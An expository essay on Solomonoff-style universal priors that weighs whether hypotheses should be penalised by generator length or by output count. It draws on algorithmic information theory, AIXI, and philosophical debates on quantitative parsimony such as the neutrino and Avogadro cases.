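# Whether universal priors should penalise hypotheses by output count or by generator length

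## What a universal prior is, and what "output count" can mean

A universal prior is a rule that gives a starting probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1964 as a foundation for inductive reasoning, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. A program of l bits contributes weight 2^-l, so each extra bit halves the contribution. No algorithm can compute such a prior exactly, so researchers treat it as an ideal in the theory of prediction, in speculative cosmology (where the hypotheses are whole universes) and in models of ideal agents.

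The rule ignores how much a program prints. There are 2^100 strings of 100 bits, about 1.3 × 10^30. A program that lists all of them needs only a counter, a loop and the number 100, and fits on one line in most programming languages. A program that prints one arbitrary string from the list generally has to contain that string, so it is about 100 bits long. Fewer than 2^90 programs are shorter than 90 bits, and each can specify at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that short. More generally, a fraction below 2^-k of n-bit strings compress by more than k bits (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Algorithmic information theory*). Suppose the listing program takes 40 bits. The hypothesis with 10^30 strings then starts out about 2^60 times as probable as the hypothesis with one, though it is unclear which of the two is simpler.

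The same question comes up for whole universes. In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, the physicist Max Tegmark observed that a typical integer n takes about log2 n bits to specify, while a trivial program generates all the integers. He used this to defend a theory on which every mathematical structure exists. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, argued that computing all computable universes takes far less information than computing one arbitrary universe. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) rejects the inference and criticises Tegmark's claim that a multiverse is the more economical theory.

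### Programs and their lengths

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape to work on. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other if its input begins with a description of that machine. The reference machine, U, is the universal machine chosen for measuring program length.

Programs for U must be self-delimiting, meaning that U can determine from the program itself where it ends, so no valid program is the beginning of another. Solomonoff's original sum lacked this condition and was infinite. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) explains why. Some machine ignores its input and always prints x, so a program that specifies this machine still prints x when any padding is added. There are 2^n paddings of n bits, and each cuts the program's weight by a factor of 2^n, so every padding length adds the same amount and the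 total grows without limit. With self-delimiting programs, the weights sum to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality).

Meeting the condition adds few bits. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes a suitable code, which puts a header in front of the string. The header starts with a row of 1s, one for each binary digit of the string's length, then has a 0 to end the row, then the length itself in binary. The number 100 has seven binary digits, so the header for a 100-bit string takes 7 + 1 + 7 = 15 bits. The header and string together take 115 bits, and the "about" in "about 100 bits" covers the header and a fixed instruction to print.

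The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that makes U print x and halt. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a thousand 9s in a row with a random thousand-digit number. A short loop prints the 9s, but the random number has no shorter program than one that writes out its digits.

K depends on U, but only up to a constant. If a c-bit program on one machine can interpret another machine's programs, then any string's complexity on the first machine exceeds its complexity on the second by at most c. This is the invariance theorem. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, warns that the constant is "not innocuous". For two fixed machines, the complexities per bit converge as a sequence grows, but for a fixed sequence, the gap can be arbitrarily large depending on which two machines are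 chosen. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any string, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. They respond with the soft assumption that the reference machine should be "natural", and admit that nobody has rigorously defined the term.

The puzzle about the 100-bit strings does not depend on the choice of U. The counting argument holds on every machine, so a perverse U can give short programs to a few strings but never to most of them. For strings of n bits, the listing program is roughly log2 n bits long, plus a constant, while a typical string needs about n bits, so the gap widens as n grows on any U.

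### From lengths to probabilities

Suppose now that coin flips supply the input to U. A particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^-l, and the probability that U prints x and halts is

m(x) = Σ 2^-l(p), summed over all halting programs p with U(p) = x.

This is the discrete universal prior, m. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) illustrates it with a string of one hundred 1s. A fair coin produces every string of that length with probability 2^-100, yet most people would suspect that a simple mechanism produced this one. Under m, the string gets far more than 2^-100 because a short loop prints it.

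The function m is a semimeasure, meaning that its values add up to at most 1. Their sum is less than 1 because U runs forever on some inputs. It is also lower semicomputable, meaning that it can be approximated from below. We can run all programs in parallel and add 2^-l(p) whenever a program p halts with x on the tape, and the running total rises towards m(x). But m is not computable, because a program that is still running may or may not halt later, so we cannot know how close the total is to m(x).

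Levin's coding theorem states that m(x) equals 2^-K(x) up to a constant factor that depends on U but not on x. Every string has infinitely many programs, but their combined contribution to m(x) is at most a fixed multiple of the shortest program's contribution. For complete strings, then, having a high universal probability is equivalent to having a short generator, up to that constant.

Prediction calls for a version that handles strings still growing. Solomonoff's M(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x, whether or not U ever stops:

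M(x) = Σ 2^-l(p), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A program is minimal here if dropping its last bit would lose part of x. After seeing x, a predictor assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1. M is again a lower semicomputable semimeasure, which for growing strings means that M(x) may exceed M(x0) + M(x1), since some programs print x and then nothing more. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two readings of the missing probability, as a real chance that the sequence ends or as a defect of the predictor. Sterkenburg finds the first reading awkward and asks why, if a binary sequence can encode anything, it should not also encode the end of the universe.

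### Two ways to state a hypothesis

In the sum for M, a hypothesis is a deterministic program with one fixed output. Scientists more often state hypotheses as probability distributions: "this coin lands heads 70% of the time". A second construction takes these as its units. It gives each lower semicomputable semimeasure ν the weight 2^-K(ν), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that approximates ν from below, and adds up the weighted predictions:

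ξ(x) = Σ 2^-K(ν) ν(x).

M and ξ agree up to a constant factor, although they are constructed differently. A fair coin illustrates why. Suppose that c bits instruct U to copy the rest of its input to the output. Treated as a distribution, the coin has weight about 2^-c and gives each 100-bit string probability 2^-100, so it contributes about 2^-(c+100) to each string. The coin can also be treated as a set of deterministic programs, each consisting of the copying instruction followed by the string to output. The program for a 100-bit string then has length c + 100, which gives the same contribution.

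Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, turn the example into a proof. Every program that produces output on U consists of a code for some machine followed by an input for that machine. Grouping the programs in M by machine code therefore makes M a weighted sum over machines. Each machine, given coin flips as input, defines one lower semicomputable semimeasure, and every such semimeasure arises in this way, apart from a technicality about the empty string. They also prove the converse, that for any mixture over all these semimeasures with positive, lower semicomputable weights, some universal machine has exactly that mixture as its M.

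The agreement covers the probability of data but not the weights on individual hypotheses. *A Technical Introduction* shows that weighting a distribution by its shortest description can give a different result from weighting it by the chance that random code implements it. A distribution with very many long implementations can get more weight by the second method. This matters for any proposal to penalise a hypothesis, because a penalty applies to the hypothesis as somebody has written it down. Sterkenburg doubts that brevity explains the success of these predictors at all. He attributes it to dominance, meaning that the mixture gives the data at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that each hypothesis in the class gives them. Many reweightings preserve dominance, so dominance alone cannot settle whether output size should count too.

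### Four meanings of "output count"

People who object that a hypothesis "produces too much" may mean any of four quantities. The table gives all four for five generators, assuming someone reads the entire output.

| Generator | Length of the output string | Strings listed | Objects or observers described | Different outputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print one hundred 1s | 100 bits | 1 | none | 1 |
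| List all 100-bit strings | about 1.3 × 10^32 bits | 2^100 | none | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin 100 times | 100 bits | 1 | none | 2^100 |
| Simulate one deterministic universe | as long as its history | 1 | perhaps billions | 1 |
| Run every program in turn | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 1 |

Output length affects the two priors differently. For a string of n zeros, a program that prints zeros forever contributes the same amount to M however large n is, so M of the string never falls below a fixed positive value. To count towards m, a program has to stop after exactly n zeros, so it must encode n, and m falls off like 2^-K(n). Even this penalty is mild and depends on how compressible n is, so m is larger for a googol of zeros than for most strings of a thousand bits.

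The number of strings listed depends on where one puts the commas. On U's tape, the list of all 100-bit strings is one long string with a very short program and no boundaries between its parts. Schmidhuber's machine has the comma as a third symbol to separate successive states of a universe, but this is a convention for reading the tape and doesn't affect the probability of the tape as a whole.

Counting objects or observers takes still more interpretation. Schmidhuber treats a living thing as a stretch of symbols within a universe's history, and he grants that one observer will see noise where another recognises life. Penalising a hypothesis for each observer would therefore require a rule for finding observers in a bit string, which neither K nor m nor M provides.

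Probabilistic hypotheses can differ in how many outputs they allow, and ordinary Bayesian updating already accounts for this. The fair-coin hypothesis is short and allows 2^100 results for 100 flips, but it gives each result a probability of only 2^-100. If all 100 flips come up 1, the odds of "always 1" relative to the fair coin increase by a factor of 2^100, without any special penalty in the prior. Tegmark makes the corresponding point about description in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, where he notes that the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 contains very little information, while a number drawn from it almost certainly contains an infinite amount.

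The listing program, unlike the coin, makes a definite prediction, though the two are easy to confuse because both are short and both involve 2^100 strings. If the program counts upwards, its output starts with a hundred zeros. As a hypothesis about any other data, it is false until one adds the data's address in the list, and that address has its own length.

None of the four quantities is the same as running time or memory. A machine that writes one symbol per step needs at least as many steps as its output has symbols, but a program may also work for 2^100 steps and then print a single bit. Output length is even less closely tied to memory, since the listing program writes some 10^32 bits with little more on its work tape than a 100-bit counter. K, m and M do not depend on running time or memory. Schmidhuber's program for all universes gives the first program every second step, the next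 program every second one of the remaining steps, and so on, so the thirtieth gets about one step in a billion. Schmidhuber remarks that nobody is in a hurry, but he later wrote in *The New AI* that some universes are fundamentally harder to compute than others, a difference that program length does not measure.

### AIXI

AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends universal priors from prediction to action. In each round the agent acts and then receives a percept, part of which is a reward. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept from all past actions and percepts. AIXI starts with a universal prior over environments, updates it on the history so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward up to some horizon. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward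 under the prior, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment. AIXI and its prior are both uncomputable, but AIXI more severely so. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the mixture over environments is lower semicomputable but the agent is not, so a world that contains a second AIXI falls outside the class of worlds the first one considers. Since AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior, a prior that also penalised output would define a different agent, for which different actions would be best.

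## Charging only for the generator

The weight 2^-l comes from a limit on total probability. When coin flips supply the machine's input, each program of l bits gets a share 2^-l of the probability. One series of flips cannot begin with two different self-delimiting programs, because the shorter one would then be the beginning of the longer one. Shares that do not overlap cannot add up to more than the whole, so

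Σ 2^-l(p) ≤ 1, summed over all programs p.

This proves Kraft's inequality. For instance, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1, so no fifth program can be added.

Each extra bit halves a program's share of the prior because the bit could have been a 0 or a 1, and the two exclude each other. A 115-bit program is the result of 115 such choices. Running it involves no further choices. When the 40-bit program that lists all 100-bit strings prints its second string, it rules out no alternative, so there is no probability to divide.

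Kraft's inequality sets a minimum penalty for program length and leaves room for further penalties on top of it. Weights of 4^-l, for example, would also sum to less than 1. A much gentler penalty is impossible, as a commenter points out in *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, because the number of programs grows exponentially with length and their probabilities must shrink to match. A prior can favour a few long programs, but not long programs in general.

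### Counting programs instead of weighting them

Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, reaches the same weights without writing 2^-l into the prior. He assumes that every computable universe exists, and that we are equally likely to be in the universe generated by any program of up to L bits, where L goes to infinity. He calls this the universal self-sampling assumption. For simplicity, he assumes the observer sees the whole universe so far. Programs may have extra bits after their end, which the machine never reads. The argument has four steps.

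1. Let u be everything observed so far, and let l be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with u.
2. Any string of up to L − l bits can follow that program as unread garbage. There are about 2^(L-l) such strings, so at least that many programs fit the observations.
3. There are not significantly more, because a large surplus of long programs would imply a program shorter than l bits, and l is already the minimum.
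4. The number of fitting programs is therefore about 2^(L-l). If the shortest program for u followed by a particular continuation has l' bits, about 2^(L-l') programs produce that continuation. Dividing gives it a probability of about 2^-(l'-l), which does not depend on L.

With L = 1,000, a 40-bit program has about 2^960 padded versions and a 115-bit program has about 2^885. The shorter program has 2^75 times as many, the same ratio as under the weights 2^-l.

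Hutter calls the third step a deep theorem. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains that it follows from the coding theorem for complete strings. Suppose 2^900 programs of 1,000 bits print x. Each has weight 2^-1000, so together they contribute 2^-100 to m(x). Since m(x) is about 2^-K(x), some program for x is at most about 100 bits long. The match is looser for growing strings, and Hutter notes that it holds only to logarithmic accuracy for some of them.

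Uniform sampling gives every program of up to L bits the same probability. Most of these programs have close to L bits, so a randomly chosen one is almost certainly long. A short program gets more total probability than a long one because it has more padded versions. Hutter adds that the result also holds for other ways of choosing the length, provided that the probability of a length falls more slowly than exponentially.

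Weighting each program of length l by 2^-l does not penalise long programs twice, even if counting already favours short ones. *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* raises the worry that it does, using a 1,000-bit program and its 2,000-bit versions, which contain code that never runs. If marking off the dead code takes g bits, there are 2^(1000-g) such versions. Each has weight 2^-2000, so together they add 2^-(1000+g), a small supplement to the original program's 2^-1000. The low weights therefore cancel the effect of having so many versions. The paper also suggests, correctly, that a uniform prior over all programs below some enormous length would behave almost exactly like the universal prior.

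In *Why Occam's Razor*, Standish starts with all infinite bit strings, all equally likely, instead of a universal machine that generates the universes. An observer reads finitely many bits of a string and attaches a meaning to them, and the remaining bits make no difference. The share of strings with a given meaning halves with each additional bit that matters, which again gives 2^-l. But the lengths now depend on how the observer reads the string, so the prior requires choosing an observer instead of a machine.

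A fraction 2^-l of all long strings begins with a given l-bit program, so counting padded programs is the coin-flip argument in another form and isn't independent evidence for penalising generator length. The counting version does make explicit the assumption that programs are equally likely. If outputs were equally likely instead, there would be no preference for simplicity, and Hutter points out that every deterministic prediction method does equally badly on average on uniformly random strings. His count covers only the programs that generate a universe, so a universe is more probable if it has more generators, regardless of how many things it contains.

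Hutter also warns against relying on the shortest program alone, because many other programs fit the past equally well but then predict something completely different. He recommends keeping every program consistent with the past and weighting each by its length, as M does.

### What a theory has to mention

In many-worlds quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. Critics objected that so many worlds violate Occam's razor, the maxim that one should not multiply entities beyond necessity. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) defended the theory in *Decoherence is Simple* by distinguishing code from its output.

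Yudkowsky starts from the conjunction rule, under which "X and Y" is never more probable than X. If we add ten true-or-false details to X, the resulting story is one of 1,024 equally detailed versions that divide the probability of X among them. The probability of X alone is the sum over all 1,024. An entity therefore lowers a theory's probability when we have to mention it explicitly in the theory, because we can then no longer sum over the alternatives.

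He illustrates this with a lottery that has sold all its million tickets, one of them to your friend. The friend argues that "I will win" is a simpler hypothesis than "someone will win", since it mentions one person and one ticket rather than a million of each. But "someone will win" covers a million mutually exclusive possibilities, and the friend's win is one of them. Picking out the friend takes about 20 bits, as 2^20 is roughly a million.

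Now suppose that the friend wins ten such lotteries in a row. The hypothesis that the friend always wins still needs those 20 bits, plus a description of how the draw is rigged. But a fair draw would produce these ten results with a probability of about 2^-200. The longer hypothesis is now far more probable, so naming an entity can outweigh the penalty for the extra length when it makes the predictions precise enough.

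A hypothesis incurs no penalty for details that nobody has to specify. Air at 22 °C can be in vastly more microscopic states than air at 20 °C, but this is no reason to distrust a thermometer that shows 22. Almost all of those states would produce the same reading, so a theory of the room need not say which one is actual. In a program, only the code has to be specified. Yudkowsky notes that a finite amount of evidence convinced physicists that a gram of hydrogen contains six hundred billion trillion atoms, and he asks how much evidence a theory with that many separately specified laws would need.

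His spaceship example compares counting laws with counting objects. A ship accelerates away from us and, if the universe keeps expanding as cosmologists expect, eventually crosses the cosmological horizon, beyond which its light can never reach us. The theory that the ship continues to exist and the theory that it vanishes at the horizon predict the same observations. Counting objects favours the second theory, which involves fewer particles, while counting laws favours the first, because the second needs an extra law that things vanish at the horizon.

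This is a good argument against a rule that always prefers fewer objects when predictions match. A graded penalty is harder to refute. If we divide a theory's weight by its number of particles, removing one ship from a universe of 10^80 particles barely changes the weight, while the extra law might add 50 bits to the theory's length. But the law applies to everything that crosses the horizon. If it leaves only one in 2^50 of the particles that would otherwise exist, the division offsets the 50 bits. If it leaves fewer, the penalty favours a universe that ends at our horizon. So the example counts against the graded penalty only if the universe is big enough.

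Yudkowsky also argues from history that the known universe has repeatedly grown, and that a razor which penalised size would have done worse each time. He reports, without giving a source, that people invoked Occam's razor against the suggestion that nebulae were distant galaxies, since this seemed to add a vast number of stars to the universe.

How much worse depends on the penalty. Suppose that astronomers had divided a theory's weight by its number of galaxies. Moving from one galaxy to 10^11 would have carried a penalty of about 37 bits, which is large enough to delay the right answer but small enough for precise measurements to overcome. If they had instead halved the weight for every galaxy, the penalty would have been about 10^11 bits, more than any observations of the time could have made up. The history is therefore strong evidence against the harsh penalty but only weak evidence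 against the mild one. Yudkowsky also leaves out cases in which a proposed enlargement of the world turned out to be wrong, and a fair test of the razor would need them.

### A coherent prior that charges for output

Yudkowsky calls penalising extra worlds "entirely defective as probability theory" and says nobody can fix it. He is right about one argument for the penalty, which treats each world as another independent guess and so misapplies the conjunction rule. If a theory's laws entail a billion worlds, the worlds have probability 1 given the laws, so "the laws and the worlds" is exactly as probable as "the laws".

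But a prior can contain a penalty that nobody derived from the conjunction rule. Let N(p) be the output count of p, here the number of separate strings that it prints, with a minimum of 1. Give each program the weight

w(p) = 2^-l(p) / N(p).

Since N(p) is at least 1, no weight is larger than 2^-l(p), so by Kraft's inequality the weights sum to at most 1. Dividing them by their sum gives an ordinary probability distribution, which Bayes's rule updates as usual. The same reasoning works for any factor between 0 and 1, even 2^-N(p), so these priors are mathematically valid, though they may be unwise.

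The factor 1/N(p) reverses the opening comparison. It lowers the weight of the program that lists all 100-bit strings from 2^-40 to 2^-140, while a 115-bit program that prints one arbitrary string stays at 2^-115. The single-string program now has 2^25 times the weight of the program that lists them all.

Sterkenburg gives a bound on the log loss of a mixture of predictors, where a predictor that gave probability q to what actually happened loses −log2 q bits. Over a sequence of any length, the mixture loses at most −log2 w bits more than a predictor with weight w. With the new weights, this maximum becomes l(p) + log2 N(p). If a true hypothesis has 2^100 outputs, the penalty can therefore increase the mixture's total loss by up to 100 bits.

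Yudkowsky anticipates a reader who asks why we can't invent a different formalism. He answers with evidence from the history of astronomy and from researchers who have tested which measures of simplicity predict well. This is the right kind of answer, but it means that the case against penalising hypotheses by output count is empirical.

Penalising output count has a mathematical drawback. We can run p and count the strings it has printed so far, but in general we cannot know whether more will come, so we can only approximate N(p) from below. The estimate of 1/N(p) therefore starts too high and falls, whereas a lower semicomputable weight requires an estimate that rises.

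The weights 2^-l(p)/N(p) are not in general lower semicomputable, meaning that no method can approximate all of them from below. For any Turing machine T, we can write a program that prints one string, runs T, and prints a second string if T halts. If the program has l bits, its weight is 2^-l when T runs forever and half of that when T halts. If we could approximate this weight from below, then whenever T runs forever, the estimate would eventually rise above half of 2^-l, and we would know that T never halts. But Alan Turing proved that no procedure can identify every machine that never halts.

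They are still computable in the limit, meaning that some procedure's estimates converge to them, though the estimates may move up and down on the way. Sterkenburg points out that the standard prior's predictions, M(x1)/M(x), are also computable only in this weaker sense. The loss therefore mainly affects the theory around the prior, where the equivalence that Wood and colleagues proved between mixtures and universal machines no longer applies.

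Infinite outputs cause a more serious problem. A generator that prints infinitely many strings gets weight zero, and no evidence can raise it, because Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by the evidence. This excludes the program that runs every other program, and also a program that prints the natural numbers in order.

A gentler function of N(p) does not help. Any penalty factor that shrinks towards zero as the count grows also excludes infinite generators, unless we exempt them, and then printing infinitely many strings would be penalised less than printing very many. A factor that levels off at 1/1,000 does not exclude infinite generators, but no hypothesis can then lose more than about ten bits, however much it prints, and the listing program keeps most of its 75-bit lead over the single string. So an output penalty either has a ceiling, and cannot settle the large cases that motivated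 it, or rules out infinite worlds before any evidence is considered.

### Objections to program length

Penalising generator length alone has problems too, starting with the choice of reference machine. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) asks what we should predict after a row of ten 0s. In an ordinary programming language, printing 0s forever takes two short lines, while printing ten 0s and then 1s requires a counter. But some universal machines have the switch built in as a basic operation, and on them the program that never switches is longer. Neth calls these machines "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are either already observed and green or not yet observed and blue. A prior built on a gruesome machine may predict that the next digit is a 1.

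*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that if no hypothesis's complexity differs by more than c bits between two machines, each hypothesis's normalised weight differs between them by a factor of at most 4^c. One factor of 2^c comes from the lengths and the other from normalising by different totals. For c = 100 the limit is 2^200, while dividing by N(p) reduces the listing program's weight by a factor of only 2^100. The choice of machine can therefore matter more for a single hypothesis than whether to penalise output count. But one constant limits the machine's effect on all hypotheses, whereas the effect of dividing by N(p) has no such limit.

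Researchers have proposed several responses to the prior's dependence on the choice of machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it. Each person can still write in a preferred language by adding an interpreter. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts as predictions of the theory only those that hold for every universal machine. This removes the arbitrariness, but the theory then can't predict what follows ten 0s. Averaging over all machines doesn't help, because the result belongs to the same class of priors, as *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves. Solomonoff long regarded the dependence as a serious flaw. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) reports that he later accepted the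 choice of machine as subjective but necessary prior information.

The most common reply is that the choice stops mattering as data accumulate. Any two universal priors dominate each other, and a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that their predictions almost surely converge. But Sterkenburg notes that for every pair of these predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. The theorem also covers only the long run.

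Neth argues that this reply conflicts with the usual answer to another objection, that nobody can compute a universal prior. Defenders answer that we can use computable approximations, but any computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. One can construct such a sequence by computing the prior's prediction at each step and writing down the less probable digit. The prior never does better than guessing on this sequence, although a program generates it. Two approximations can give probability zero to different sequences, and then the convergence theorem no longer covers them. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showed that if one prior gives positive probability to something to which another gives zero, it must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same data.

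Defenders of the universal prior can therefore appeal to convergence or to computable approximations, but not both. They could reply that the uncomputable prior represents one's real beliefs and the approximations only help to calculate them, but Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold uncomputable beliefs. The dilemma does not support penalising hypotheses by output count, since the prior with weights 2^-l(p)/N(p) also depends on the machine and is even further from being computable.

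The remaining objection is that the theory presupposes the simplicity it seems to justify. Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument for simplicity as follows. Solomonoff's predictors favour compressible sequences, and they are reliable because their predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever the source of the data is lower semicomputable. A preference for simplicity therefore leads to the truth.

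He replies that every Bayesian mixture has a guarantee of this kind, because it converges to the truth if the truth is one of its hypotheses. Wood and colleagues showed that Solomonoff's predictors are mixtures over the lower semicomputable hypotheses. The argument then no longer involves simplicity. It establishes only that predictors which assume a lower semicomputable source do well when the source is lower semicomputable.

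Hutter's counting argument does not settle the question, because his claimed proof of Occam's razor assumes that all programs are equally likely. Sterkenburg's more recent work shows that the same class of priors can be obtained without that assumption. The universal machines can be fed flips of a biased coin, so that a 1 is more probable than a 0 and length no longer determines a program's weight. Hutter regards the underlying assumption, that the world has some computable structure, as about as safe as the assumption that classical logic is good for reasoning. Even if he is right, computable structure requires only dominance, which a penalty on output also preserves unless the output is infinite.

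## Charging for the number of things

The axioms of probability allow a prior to penalise output but provide no reason to do so. Philosophers have looked for one in the way scientists choose theories. They call a preference for fewer kinds of entity qualitative parsimony and a preference for fewer individual entities quantitative parsimony. Here, the output count is the number of objects that exist according to a theory, such as particles, atoms or planets.

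David Lewis thought that parsimony matters only for kinds of things, not for how many there are of each kind. In *Counterfactuals* (1973) he wrote that he recognised "no presumption whatever in favour of quantitative parsimony". This helped him defend modal realism, the theory that every way the world could have been is a world as real as ours. As *Modal Realism* explains, everyone already believes in one world, so Lewis was only asking for more of the same kind of thing.

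This defence depends on how finely we divide things into kinds. Joseph Melia objected that Lewis believes in things of every possible kind, and John Divers replied that Lewis believes in just two kinds, individuals and sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Simplicity* raises the same difficulty for physics, where it is unclear whether a new arrangement of known particles is a new kind of particle.

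Jonathan Schaffer proposed penalising a theory only for its fundamental entities, and not for anything derived from them. His rule, the Laser, resembles a prior that penalises the generator but not its output. Baron and Tallant (2018) object in *Do Not Revise Ockham's Razor Without Necessity* that such rules do not match the way scientists choose theories. Planets, for example, are not fundamental, yet astronomers prefer to explain a disturbed orbit with one unseen planet instead of several.

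### One neutrino or seventeen million

In *Quantitative Parsimony*, Nolan (1997) answers Lewis with two cases from the history of science. The first concerns beta decay, in which an atomic nucleus emits an electron. Physicists in the 1920s and 1930s found that the nucleus lost more energy than the electron carried away. Niels Bohr was willing to give up the conservation of energy in atomic reactions. Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an undetected neutral particle carried away the missing energy, and Enrico Fermi developed the idea into a theory of the neutrino, which he published in 1934. The neutrino also accounted for a missing half unit of spin, another quantity that physicists expected to be conserved.

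Two lighter particles, or seventeen million, would have made up the difference equally well. Pauli mentioned in passing that there might be more than one, but neither he nor Fermi seriously considered such theories. Nolan argues that if the number of particles didn't matter, they should have suspended judgement about it. Instead they settled on one, and Nolan finds it hard to believe that this was a mistake.

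Nolan rejects two attempts to explain the preference without counting. The additional particles are not superfluous, because removing any one of the seventeen million leaves a little energy missing again. The larger theory also doesn't posit more kinds. Its light particles may differ in kind from Pauli's neutrino, but each theory adds exactly one new kind.

The other case comes from chemistry, where two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen combine into two volumes of steam. If equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules, each oxygen molecule must split in two, so Amedeo Avogadro proposed in 1811 that it contains two atoms. Any even number would have fitted the measurements, and André-Marie Ampère proposed four, for geometrical reasons. Nolan thinks that without such a reason, a theory with eight thousand atoms per molecule would have been arbitrary and bad.

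He counts things within each kind, because if all things were counted together, anyone who believes in infinitely many mathematical sets would have no reason to care about the number of neutrinos. He also suggests that adding thirty things to one matters more than adding thirty to several billion. He admits that he cannot explain why fewer should be better, and that two historical cases are limited evidence.

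### Explanations of the preference

Baker (2003) offers an explanation in *Quantitative Parsimony and Explanatory Power*. He considers only the missing spin and writes H*n* for the hypothesis that each decay releases *n* neutrinos of spin 1/(2*n*). H1 has one neutrino of spin 1/2, and H10 has ten of spin 1/20. Under every hypothesis the spins add up to 1/2, and Baker argues that the hypotheses are equally elegant and have the same number of adjustable parameters.

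H1 and H10 differ in how well they explain what nobody had observed. Physicists were studying many kinds of particle decay at the time, and none had shown a missing spin of 1/20. A supporter of H1 can explain this by supposing that no particle has so little spin. A supporter of H10 believes such particles exist, and has to add a law that they only ever appear in tens. The same problem arises for a missing 9/20 or 11/20. H1 explains every absence that H10 does, as well as some that H10 doesn't.

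Baker tests his account on an imaginary history in which physicists already accept undetectable particles of spin 1/2 and of spin 1/20. Beta decay could then release one spin-1/2 particle or ten spin-1/20 particles. On either hypothesis, physicists would have to explain why no spin of 1/20 is found missing, and Baker finds that the preference for one particle becomes much weaker or disappears. On his account, number matters only because of what it helps to explain. He restricts the account to identical objects whose contributions add up. This excludes planets, since they differ in mass and their gravitational pulls can cancel out.

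Jansson and Tallant (2017), in *Quantitative Parsimony: Probably for the Better*, derive the preference from the conjunction rule. Suppose H1 starts out at least as probable as H2, which has two neutrinos of spin 1/4. Nobody has observed a spin-1/4 neutrino from beta decay acting alone. H1 entails this, but H2 entails it only with an added assumption, such as that nobody has yet done the right experiment or that a law keeps the neutrinos in pairs. H2 with that assumption is less probable than H2 alone, and therefore less probable than H1. This use of the conjunction rule is sound because H2 does not entail the assumption. If physicists had strong independent evidence for a pairing law, the gap would almost close, as it should.

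The argument also applies to planets. Urbain Le Verrier inferred an unseen planet from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. Two planets could have caused the same irregularities, but only if their masses and orbits happened to produce the same combined effect as one planet.

The argument works less well for Avogadro. With two atoms per molecule, the gases could form two volumes of H2O or one of H4O2. With four atoms, there are three possibilities. Jansson and Tallant treat the possibilities as equally likely, so the observed two volumes have a probability of 1/2 with two atoms and 1/3 with four. Odds of 3 to 2 are only a weak reason to prefer two atoms. The reasoning also does not consistently favour smaller numbers. An oxygen molecule with twelve atoms can split evenly in six ways (counting no split at all), but one with fourteen can do so in only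 four, so fourteen would be more plausible than twelve. Eight thousand atoms can split evenly in 28 ways, which makes the observed result only 14 times less likely than with two atoms.

Jansson and Tallant also argue that we should not count everything in the universe. If a smaller total were better, we would have some reason to believe that the universe will end soon, before many more beta decays occur. They quote the philosopher of physics David Wallace, who observes that physicists do not rate cosmologies by their number of galaxies. Counting within each kind, as Nolan does, does not avoid the problem. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many neutrinos however many each decay releases, yet the theory that each decay releases only one still seems better. Jansson and Tallant therefore count only the things that a hypothesis uses to explain a particular fact.

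### What it costs to state a number

We can test program length against these judgements. Take a program for beta decay that leaves a gap for the number N of neutrinos and calculates each neutrino's spin as 1/(2N). If we fill the gap with the shortest program for N, which has K(N) bits, the whole theory needs at most K(N) bits plus a constant. It cannot need much less, because a short addition to any program that generates the theory's decays would make it count the neutrinos in one decay and print N, and no program for N is shorter than K(N). The length of the theory is therefore K(N), up to a constant that does not depend on N.

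According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harold Jeffreys gave a law the prior probability 2^-k, where k includes the absolute values of its coefficients. A coefficient of seventeen million would then add seventeen million bits to the penalty. Dividing a theory's weight by N, as in 2^-l(p)/N(p), adds only log2 N bits.

The table compares these penalties with the length of N in the self-delimiting code described earlier, which puts a header before the binary digits. K(N) is at most this length plus a constant for the decoding instruction.

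| Neutrinos per decay, N | Bits if the cost is N | Bits if the cost is log2 N | Bits in the self-delimiting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 207 | 207 | 7.7 | 17 |
| 17,438,926 | 17,438,926 | 24.1 | 36 |
| 10^24 | 10^24 | 79.7 | 95, or 23 plus an instruction to take a power |

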